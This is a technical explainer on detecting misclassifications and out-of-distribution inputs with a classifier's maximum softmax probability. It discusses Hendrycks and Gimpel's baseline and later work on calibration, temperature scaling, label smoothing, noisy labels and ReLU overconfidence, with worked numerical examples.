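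Detecting topics left out of training is a form of near OOD detection because they come from the same collection as the training topics. Results ranged from 75% on newsgroups to 95% on Reuters with 40 topics, so a shared source doesn't by itself make unfamiliar topics hard to detect.

Success at detecting errors also doesn't guarantee success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, or vice versa. For the newsgroup classifier, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 89% but new topics with only 75%. For the IMDB classifier, it detected errors with an AUROC of 82% and product reviews with 95%.

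The lowest AUROC was 61%, for a tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the weblogs as unusually close to the training data. The tagger also works word by word, so the detector had to judge each word from its context, and many words are used the same way in a blog post as in a newspaper. All the AUROCs in the paper differ from chance with high statistical significance, but 61% is still "poor" on a rough scale that the authors suggest but call debatable, where 90% or more is "excellent".

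Several of these tests involve covariate shift. A product review is still positive or negative, and the words in a tweet still have parts of speech, so the classifier may well label them correctly. The authors did not report how accurate the classifiers were on these inputs. An AUROC of 95% on product reviews therefore shows that the MSP separates them from movie reviews, but it doesn't show that rejecting them would prevent mistakes.

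### Two inconsistencies in the paper

Hendrycks and Gimpel first state that only correctly classified ID test examples count as positive, but later state that all ID test examples do. The choice affects the results because misclassified images tend to have low MSPs, which makes them easy to confuse with OOD inputs.

The evidence supports the first description. The code on notebook.community computes the MNIST results both ways, and the figures in the first version of the paper match the output that uses only correctly classified digits. In the final paper, the chance level of the AUPR for ID images against Gaussian noise is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so with equal amounts of noise the two levels would be the same if every image were included.

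Including misclassified test images changes the AUROC by less than one percentage point on MNIST, since the network makes so few errors. The change could be much larger on CIFAR-100, where about a fifth of the test images are misclassified. If those images received higher confidence than SUN scenes only half the time, including them would lower the AUROC from 91% to about 83%.

The second inconsistency concerns the mean MSPs of the OOD images. The authors write that these are above 75%, but their table lists 72% for CIFAR-10 against SUN and 56% for CIFAR-100 against SUN. Two rows that pool the scenes with noise are also below 75%. The sentence is probably left over from the first version of the paper, where only one row contradicted it, at 69%. Their underlying point, that OOD images can receive high MSPs, still holds. An even split over 100 classes would give an MSP of 1%, so 56% is very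 high for a picture that belongs to none of them.

### Speech and the blank symbol

The first speech network transcribed recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English, into phones (individual speech sounds). At each moment it assigned a probability to every phone and to a "blank" symbol, meaning no new phone should be written down. Networks trained this way predict a blank most of the time and a phone only in brief spikes.

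The MSP would then mostly measure the network's confidence in the blank, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit before applying the softmax. Suppose the blank has a logit of 9 at two moments, while two phones have logits of 4 and 0 at the first moment and 2 and 1.5 at the second. With the blank included, the MSPs are 99.3% and 99.9%, so the second prediction looks slightly more certain. Without it, they are 98% and 62%, which shows the network's uncertainty between the two phones at the second moment.

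The authors then added recorded background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcription errors more than doubled. The MSP separated clean from noisy recordings almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 98% and 100% for all eight kinds of noise. The AUROC was only 85% for recordings of Chinese speech. The authors did not test misclassification detection here because a transcription can have any number of mistakes, so it is seldom simply right or wrong.

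### When noise barely hurts the classifier

A second speech network, which was fully connected, gave very different results. It took 11 consecutive slices of audio, called frames, and predicted the phone (speech sound) in the middle one. It misclassified 29.69% of clean frames and, on average, 30.43% of noisy ones, so the noise added only about 7 errors per 1,000 frames.

The MSP's average AUROC for this network was just 80%. Restaurant noise, for example, gave 98% with the first network and 68% with the second. The authors suggest that the noise had hardly affected the classification, so it barely changed the softmax probabilities. The two networks also differ in design and in what they predict, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. But the explanation fits how the detector works, since the MSP drops only when the classifier becomes less sure.

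Accepting the noisy frames does little harm if the aim is to avoid wrong predictions, because the classifier is nearly as accurate on them as on clean ones. But the detector misses too many of them to be a good way of noticing a faulty microphone or a change in conditions. Hendrycks and Gimpel had this second purpose in mind, and argued that it can be important to detect an OOD input even when it doesn't greatly confuse the network.

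### The abnormality module

To show that the MSP could be beaten, the authors built a detector that uses more of the network's information. They called it the abnormality module, and it takes three steps:

1. Train the classifier together with a decoder, a set of extra layers that tries to rebuild the input from the classifier's hidden features.
2. Freeze the classifier and decoder, and compute the squared difference between each part of the input and its reconstruction.
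3. Train a further small network to tell clean training examples from distorted ones. Its output is a score between 0 and 1 for how normal the input is.

The decoder learns to rebuild only the kind of data it trained on, so it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. A high reconstruction error can therefore indicate an unusual input even when the classifier's confidence is high.

In the code for the digit experiment, from notebook.community's *MNIST Abnormality Module*, the last network receives the squared differences, the logits and the features from the classifier's second hidden layer. In the first step, the training loss weights classification at 0.9 and reconstruction at 0.1. In the third step, each training batch is one third clean digits, one third digits with added Gaussian noise, and one third digits that are blurred or rotated by 90 degrees. Zeros get noise instead of a rotation,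 presumably because a rotated zero still looks like a zero.

For speech, the authors trained the module on artificial noise (white, pink and brown, which differ in how much energy they have at low frequencies) and tested it on the recorded background noise and Chinese speech. These are the AUROCs for the second speech network:

| Test audio | MSP | Abnormality module |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 75% | 100% |
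| Babble | 94% | 100% |
| Car | 70% | 98% |
| Exhibition | 91% | 98% |
| Restaurant | 68% | 95% |
| Subway | 76% | 96% |
| Street | 89% | 98% |
| Train | 80% | 100% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 97% |

The gains were largest where the MSP did worst, and the module was not trained on these recorded noises. The gain was smaller on Chinese speech, which is unfamiliar but not distorted. On MNIST, the module raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%, and the AUROC for the printed characters of notMNIST from 87% to 100%. In the run on notebook.community, it scored only 1.07% of the clean MNIST test digits as abnormal.

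The comparison isn't entirely even, because the module trains on examples of abnormal inputs, made with distortions that someone has to choose, while the MSP needs no such examples. One of the MNIST tests uses Gaussian noise, which is close to the module's training examples. The module also needs a decoder trained alongside the classifier, so it cannot simply be added to an existing classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel write in their introduction that the module beats the baseline on some tasks but not all, yet it wins every comparison in their two tables of results. They report no results for the module on CIFAR or on text.

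### An attempt at a meaningful confidence value

An appendix to the paper covers a different goal, producing a confidence value that can be read as the probability that a prediction is correct. The MSP is badly suited to this because, with n classes, it can never fall below 1/n, even for an input that belongs to none of them.

The authors tried the logistic function of the largest logit instead:

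c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

where z is the largest logit. This value can be close to zero when every logit is low. With logits of −2 and −5, for example, the MSP is 95% but c is only 12%.

One of the two scores for c, the probability alignment score, averages 2c − 1 over the test set, with a plus sign for correct predictions and a minus sign for wrong ones. It was 97% on MNIST, 88% on CIFAR-10, 74% on the tweets and 67% on IMDB. These scores are high mostly because the classifiers are usually right. Setting c to 100% for every input would give about 97%, 89%, 73% and 73%.

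The authors anticipated this problem and added a "soft F1" score, which measures how well low confidence coincides with errors. Constant full confidence would score zero, and c scored between 24% and 29% on the four datasets. The authors concluded that there was much room for improvement.

### Comparing with the method instead of its numbers

The two versions of the paper show how much the results depend on the classifier. In the first version, the authors trained narrower CIFAR networks for 31 epochs (passes through the training data). For the final version, they kept the same detector but doubled the networks' width, trained them for 50 epochs and specified a different activation function.

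| AUROC of the MSP | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors | 93% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, errors | 86% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, SUN scenes | 94% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 84% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, SUN scenes | 80% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 84% | 88% |

Between the first and final versions of the paper, the misclassification detection results hardly changed, but two of the out-of-distribution results rose by more than 10 points. The CIFAR-10 network's mean maximum softmax probability on Gaussian noise fell from 98% to 77%. The first version's introduction used the 98% figure as its example of overconfidence, and the final version replaced it with the MNIST network's 91%.

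In the first version, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution also beat the MSP on CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 93% compared with 84%. The authors dropped this example from the final version, in which the MSP reached 88% with the new network.

These changes are large enough to reverse a comparison. A new detector with an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise would beat the MSP by 11 points using the first version's figures but lose to it by 2 points using the final version's.

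Hendrycks and Gimpel advise later researchers to test new detectors on a variety of tasks and architectures, and suggest MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets as a basic set. They recommend reporting AUROC, AUPR and the classifier's accuracy. They advise against tying evaluations to the exact networks and datasets of the 2016 experiments, since machine learning systems keep changing. Researchers should compute the MSP on their own classifiers and compare their detector with that rather than with the published numbers.

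## Why can a badly calibrated probability still flag mistakes and unfamiliar inputs?

Detection only requires the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to be higher for correct predictions than for errors and unfamiliar inputs. The MSP can meet this requirement even if it is badly calibrated, meaning that its values don't match the observed accuracy.

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions. Three are correct, with MSPs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two are wrong, with MSPs of 0.95 and 0.94. The mean MSP is 96.6% but the accuracy is only 60%, so the classifier is badly overconfident. Yet every correct prediction scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 0.96 rejects exactly the two errors.

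Suppose another classifier also gets three out of five predictions right but gives all five an MSP of 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because identical scores cannot rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The overconfident classifier's five predictions all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so its calibration error is 0.966 − 0.60 = 0.366.

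On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high. Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less accurate. Such overconfidence does not harm a detector as long as it preserves the order of the scores.

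### Chow's rule

Chow's rule explains why the largest class probability is a natural score for detecting errors. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for an input x. A classifier that predicts this class is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), and any other prediction would be wrong at least as often.

Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and a correct prediction costs nothing. Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), and rejecting it costs c. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

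m(x) ≥ 1 − c.

The overall loss is an average over inputs, so it is lowest when we choose the option with the lower expected loss for each input. For example, if the loss from a rejection is a fifth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.80.

Ranking inputs by m(x) is also optimal when a designer fixes the share of inputs to accept, because accepting those with the highest m(x) gives the lowest error rate. Suppose three equally common inputs have m(x) values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. Accepting the first two gives an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 22.5% for the first and third.

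Even an optimal score cannot perfectly separate correct predictions from mistakes. For these three inputs, the true probabilities give the highest AUROC of any score computed from them, but it is only 73% because the classifier is sometimes wrong at 0.95 and often right at 0.60.

The score doesn't have to equal m(x), either. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that any score that puts inputs in the same order is just as good. Their example raises the true probability to the 1,000th power, which turns 0.99 into about 0.00004 and 0.90 into about 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither result is useful as a probability, but the order is unchanged.

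A real softmax output only approximates the true probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the two are equal, but a network learns from a limited number of images and fits some kinds better than others. So 1 − MSP is not the chance of error, and a designer has to set the threshold with labelled held-out data instead of calculating it from the costs.

Miscalibration is more serious when it changes the order of the predictions. Suppose one photograph has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.93 and its predicted class has a true probability of 0.90, while another has an MSP of 0.97 but a true probability of only 0.60. A threshold of 0.95 rejects the safer prediction and accepts the riskier one, and no other threshold can accept the safer one alone.

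A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate certain predictions from doubtful ones, because calibration measures average accuracy over all inputs with the same score. Suppose half of the predictions at 0.80 are certain to be right and the other half are right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated because 80% of these predictions are right on average, but it is the same for both groups.

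Because Chow's rule covers only known classes, the MSP's success on OOD inputs needs a different explanation.

### Temperature scaling can change the order

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the best way to calibrate a trained network. This method divides every logit by the same number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A designer chooses the temperature to make the probabilities fit labelled held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which reduces overconfidence. The predicted class stays the same because the largest logit remains the largest.

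Temperature scaling lowers or raises all the MSPs together, so it might seem to leave their order alone. With three or more classes, it can change the order:

| Logits | Gaps below the largest logit | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −10 | 1 and 12 | 0.731 | 0.453 |
| 2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.752 | 0.374 |

At T = 1 the second input has the higher MSP, but at T = 10 the first one does. To see why, write the MSP in terms of the gaps d between the largest logit and each of the others:

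MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d₁/T) + exp(−d₂/T) + …).

At a low temperature, the smallest gap dominates the sum. The first input's second-highest logit is only 1 below the top, so its MSP is lower. At a high temperature, the MSP depends mostly on the average gap, which is 6.5 for the first input and 1.8 for the second. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.15, so even mild scaling can change how a detector ranks inputs.

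With two classes there is only one logit gap, d, and the MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). A larger gap gives a larger MSP at every positive temperature, so changing the temperature can't change how inputs are ranked. With more classes, the temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking. ODIN, a later detector built on the MSP, uses temperature to improve detection rather than calibration.

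### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

A common criticism of softmax confidence is that nothing makes it fall on inputs far from the training data. In a plot for a classifier with two input variables, confidence rises as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes, even where there is no training data. If this fully described how confidence behaves on OOD inputs, the MSP would detect them no better than chance.

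In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report AUROCs from 75% to 99% for softmax confidence across datasets and networks, and note that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute softmax confidence's performance to the geometry of the last layer and to the way deep networks filter their inputs.

The last layer receives a list of features, which can be treated as an arrow, or vector, z. Each class has its own weight vector w, and ignoring a small constant, its logit is

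logit = |w| × |z| × cos θ,

where |w| and |z| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. The logit is large when the features are strong and point in the direction of the class. The MSP is low near a boundary, where two or more classes have similar logits. To be caught by a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, an OOD input has to land roughly closer to a boundary than 95% of the ID inputs do.

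Pearce and colleagues show mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, training favours class weight vectors of equal length spread evenly in all directions. With three classes, they would be 120 degrees apart. The features of each class form a tight cluster far from the origin in the direction of its weight vector, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters. Trained networks came close to this arrangement, although when there were many classes, related ones, such as dog breeds, had more similar weight vectors.

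Researchers tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters by training small networks on three classes of digits. They froze these weights in different positions in some networks and let them adjust during training in others. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but they were good at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust.

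This geometry helps only if unfamiliar inputs land between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do, because a deep network keeps the features that distinguish its training classes and discards most other information. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of those features, which makes z shorter, or combines them in unusual ways, which makes z point between the classes.

A shorter z has the same effect as a higher temperature. The photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.936. Halving the length of z halves the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the MSP falls to 0.736.

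Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula for K classes:

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|z| × (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))).

Here θ is the angle to the nearest class, and the formula assumes ideal geometry and equal logits for all the other classes. With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the MSP is 99.96%. Halving the length lowers it to 94.6%, reducing the cosine to 0.4 instead lowers it to 94.9%, and doing both lowers it to 58.9%. An input whose features are only weaker, or only combined in an unusual way, can therefore still get a high MSP. But if most ID inputs score above 99%, even 95% is low enough to flag an input.

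They also tested the filtering effect directly by giving a digit classifier more than 100 million random patterns of black and white pixels. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but contained shapes resembling the predicted digits. This supports the idea that the network responds to familiar features, but also shows that noise can contain enough of them to get a high score.

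The plots with two input variables are misleading because such a simple classifier has few features to extract. The easiest way to create an unfamiliar input for that classifier is to multiply a training point by a large number, which also multiplies the features and raises the confidence. Pixel values in ordinary images are limited, so this can't happen to the same extent.

### Missing familiar features

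A closely related explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, holds that a classifier's scores fall for a new object mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from one of those classes strongly activates about ten features on average, while an image from one of the other four classes strongly activates only about six.

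If blurring the object in a photograph weakens a feature, the feature was probably responding to the object and not to the background. When a classifier of eight kinds of object was tested on photographs of seven other kinds, nearly all the variation in its largest logit came from features that respond to the object and normally count in favour of a class.

This evidence concerns the largest logit, not the MSP, which doesn't change if every logit falls by the same amount. Missing features lower the MSP only when they reduce the gaps between the logits, as happens when all the features weaken by the same proportion.

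The hypothesis also predicts detection errors. A partly hidden cat may look unfamiliar because some of its usual features aren't visible. A photograph of a cat and an unknown animal may score high because the cat supplies all the familiar features. New classes that closely resemble trained ones are difficult for the same reason. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confidently mistakes the new class for a known one.

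### How much does the last layer lose?

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why detection fails. They trained a network on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They then compared softmax confidence with a density score, which measures how close an input's features are to those of the training data. The table shows the AUROCs:

| Trained on | MSP | Entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
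| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% |

The density score beats entropy by 4.2 points on average. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to OOD inputs that fall away from the training data but where the softmax is still confident, and to overlap between the training classes, which gives some ID inputs low confidence too.

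They attribute the remaining 7.4-point gap between the density score and a perfect 100% to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same last-layer features. No score computed from those features can separate such images. The estimated loss from overlap ranges from 0.5 points on MNIST to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures depend on how well the density score works, because any weakness in it counts as overlap.

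Both problems nearly disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet. The average AUROC was 99.0% for the MSP and 100.0% for the density score. But these networks classified different data, including satellite images, pets and flowers, so easier tests may explain part of the improvement.

All these experiments used unrelated datasets as out-of-distribution data. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar input, and their results don't cover images designed to fool a classifier. Ray and Srivastava (2026) still cite Pearce and colleagues' explanation in *VOLTA*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods.

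### Label smoothing can improve calibration and spoil the ranking

Some training methods can also damage the order of a network's scores. Normally, the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of the target and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

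Label smoothing often makes a classifier more accurate and can improve its calibration by discouraging extreme probabilities. It is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention using it. But Xia and colleagues found that it consistently made the maximum softmax probability (MSP) worse at detecting errors.

This is surprising because smoothing the true probabilities wouldn't change their order. A probability p becomes (1 − α)p + α/K, which still increases with p, so a network that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would rank its predictions just as well as before. The problem arises because real networks fit some inputs better than others.

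Xia and colleagues explain it by comparing how training changes the logits with and without label smoothing. The extra downward push on the largest logit is

α × (1 − P(error) − 1/K),

where P(error) is the true chance that the prediction is wrong. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.085 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right, but only 0.02 for one that is 30% likely to be right. If the two predictions start with the same MSP, the better one loses more confidence.

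This calculation describes the pressure at only one moment in training, but networks trained with label smoothing showed the expected pattern. Among their predictions with the same MSP, the wrong ones had larger top logits than the correct ones. Networks trained without label smoothing showed little difference.

To measure the effect, Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in α. They tested them on ImageNet photographs mixed with sketches of the same classes, an example of covariate shift. The table shows the error rates of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, when it accepted only its most confident 10% of predictions:

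| Label smoothing (α) | Accepted photographs | Accepted sketches | All accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Label smoothing made this network slightly more accurate over all images, but with α = 0.1, its most confident predictions contained nearly three times as many errors. A vision transformer showed the same pattern less strongly, with the error rate among its most confident predictions rising from 1.4% to 2.9%. On photographs alone, keeping errors to at most 1% would have required rejecting nearly all predictions from the networks trained with label smoothing.

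The damage also appeared when networks labelled each pixel of a street scene. Two networks, one trained with label smoothing and one without, misclassified part of a pavement as road. The network trained without label smoothing had low confidence there, so a detector could have flagged the mistake, but the one trained with it was extremely confident.

Much of the damage from label smoothing can be reversed without retraining. Xia and colleagues divided the logits by a measure of their size and used the largest result as the score instead of the MSP. This penalises predictions with unusually large logits, which are more often wrong after label smoothing. It greatly improved the ranking for networks trained with label smoothing but made little difference for networks trained normally. Comparisons between a new detector and the MSP should therefore state how the classifier was trained, since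 the detector may only be repairing damage from label smoothing.

### Wrong training labels

Many datasets contain wrong labels. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean or noisy labels and tested 20 OOD detectors with each classifier. Some of the noisy labels came from real annotators. Others were artificial, including uniform noise, which changes labels at random regardless of the image or class.

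The table shows the MSP's AUROC for OOD detection. Each value is the median over the test datasets for the best classifier trained on those labels:

| Training data | Wrong labels | Clean labels | Real noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 91.3% | 85.1% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 91.3% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 26% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
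| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 40% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| Clothing1M (clothes from shopping sites) | 38% | 77.6% | 66.0% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the damage had already occurred when 9% of the labels were wrong. Uniform label noise was usually worse than real label noise. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real mistakes are concentrated in certain classes and kinds of image, so a network can learn to be less confident about those and stay confident elsewhere. Random mistakes lower its confidence on everything familiar, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish. On Clothing1M, however, the MSP did worse with real noise.

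Part of the decline follows directly from lower accuracy. For ID images that the classifier got wrong, the MSP's median AUROC against OOD images was about 50%. In other words, it couldn't tell familiar images that confused the classifier from unfamiliar ones. The overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct ID images + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for wrong ID images.

Suppose the MSP separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 95%, and misclassified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 50%. The overall AUROC is then 92.8% if the classifier's accuracy is 95%, but 81.5% if its accuracy is 70%, even though the MSP separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images equally well in both cases. Of the 20 detectors, the MSP's performance correlated most strongly with accuracy.

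When the aim is to find new classes, low scores for misclassified in-distribution images cause false alarms, and a less accurate classifier produces more of them.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on the classifiers trained with noisy labels. When they chose the temperature that best fitted clean held-out ID labels, as is usual for calibration, OOD detection was worse than with the plain MSP. Choosing it with OOD examples gave a statistically significant improvement, but one too small to matter in practice.

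## Why does it miss some unfamiliar inputs?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) would miss some unfamiliar inputs even if the classifier were perfect. Take two equally common classes and a single measurement x. In class A, x follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In class B the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the same. The log-odds of B against A are

log(p(x|B) / p(x|A)) = ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2 = 2x,

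so the true probability of B is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). A classifier that computes this exactly is right 84% of the time, and no classifier can do better.

At x = 10, the probability of B is 99.9999998%, but only about one input in 2 × 10¹⁹ is that large. At x = 0, where the combined data are densest, the probability is only 50%. A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs falls at an MSP of about 0.55, so the detector rejects only inputs between −0.10 and 0.10, which are the most typical ones. If out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs clustered around 10, it would miss all of them, and its AUROC would be almost 0%.

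In the example, the score is mistakenly high for the outlier at 10 and mistakenly low for the in-distribution input at 0. Neither mistake comes from an error in the probabilities. Chow's rule implies that this score is the best possible for detecting misclassifications, because the classifier is wrong half the time near 0 and almost never wrong on class B inputs near 10.

The classifier has no term for inputs from a third class. Suppose one input in a million came from a third class with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. At x = 10, the odds would be nearly 800 billion to one in favour of that class. The classifier's probability of 99.9999998% is correct only on the assumption that the input belongs to A or B.

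### Why a ReLU network grows more confident far away

The log-odds in this example are a straight line, so they keep growing as x does. Many deep networks behave the same way far enough from the data. They use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain of some class in nearly every direction. The proof has three steps:

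1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such formula in each. Mathematicians call this a piecewise affine function.
2. Multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.
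3. In that last region, the gap between any two logits is α times one constant plus another constant. The class with the steepest logit pulls ahead of all the others, the gaps grow without limit, and the MSP approaches 1.

Suppose in the last region the cat logit is 0.3α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.1α + 2. They are equal at α = 5, where the MSP is 50%. At α = 50, the cat logit is 9 higher and the MSP is 99.99%.

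The theorem requires the logits of different classes to have different slopes within each region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Nearly every direction" excludes only the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The result covers convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, but not vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine.

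Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by 10 divides the slopes by 10, so confidence rises more slowly but still approaches 1.

The softmax function does not cause the problem either, since it gives low confidence far from the training data in radial basis function networks. In this older design, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. With two classes, bumps of the form exp(−distance²), and bump weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, their formula guarantees each class a probability between 49% and 51% at any input more than 2.5 from every training point. In the two-class example, such a network would give class B a probability of about 50%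 at x = 10. That is a badly wrong estimate, but the low confidence is a much better warning that the input is unfamiliar.

### Real images have limits

Hein and colleagues acknowledge, as Pearce and colleagues do, that pixel values are limited. Pixel values here lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the limit gives. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. They then moved the pixel values back into the legal range and counted how many of the images still scored above 95%:

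| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Legal images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

So the networks were confident about meaningless images even within the legal range, although moving the values back into it left many pixels exactly at the upper limit. In a harsher test, the researchers started from smoothed noise and searched for nearby images with high confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. None of the resulting images looked like a digit or an object, but their mean MSP reached 100% for all four networks. The AUROC was at most 3.5%, so the noise nearly always scored above real test images.

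Training the networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise helped on CIFAR-10, where the factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but not on CIFAR-100, where it stayed at 9.9.

These images come from a deliberate search, like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, and a camera would rarely produce them. The same CIFAR-10 network did much better on ordinary photographs. Its mean MSP was 95% on its own test images and between 74% and 80% on four other datasets, with AUROCs from 85% to 87%. The theorem therefore explains why so many nonsense images receive high confidence, but most of the misses on ordinary photographs need another explanation.

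### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label uncertainty, which is doubt about which trained class is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures label uncertainty. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the two uncertainties rise and fall together, but in the two-class example label uncertainty falls as OOD uncertainty rises.

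Some researchers think the problem is relying on a classifier's outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs, whichever score is used. Training does not require a classifier to learn features that separate its classes from everything else, and a better formula applied to the same outputs cannot recover information that the network never extracted.

In the simplest experiment, a small convolutional network was trained to tell cars from trucks and then shown dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs "truck", and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. The pictures were clear, so poor image quality was not the cause.

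A second network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave it images of dogs, the features in its last hidden layer almost coincided with those of the cats. A detector that uses distances between features instead of logits also failed here, with an AUROC of 53.7%.

This result fits the familiarity hypothesis, which predicts that a detector will tend to miss a new class that shares its features with a trained one. But networks with two or three classes are an extreme case, because separating so few classes takes few features. The tests on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are a stricter check on the hypothesis.

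### Cluttered photographs and striped textures

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. A picture of a desk might reasonably be labeled as a keyboard, a monitor or a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one correct label. Five models, including one pretrained on internet-scale data, made much less certain predictions on these images than on the rest of ImageNet.

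Scores computed from the logits separated the cluttered images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The cluttered images correspond to the familiar but uncertain inputs in the two-class example. The test deliberately uses difficult familiar images, so it doesn't measure the detector's average performance, but a camera pointed at a busy room would capture many such images.

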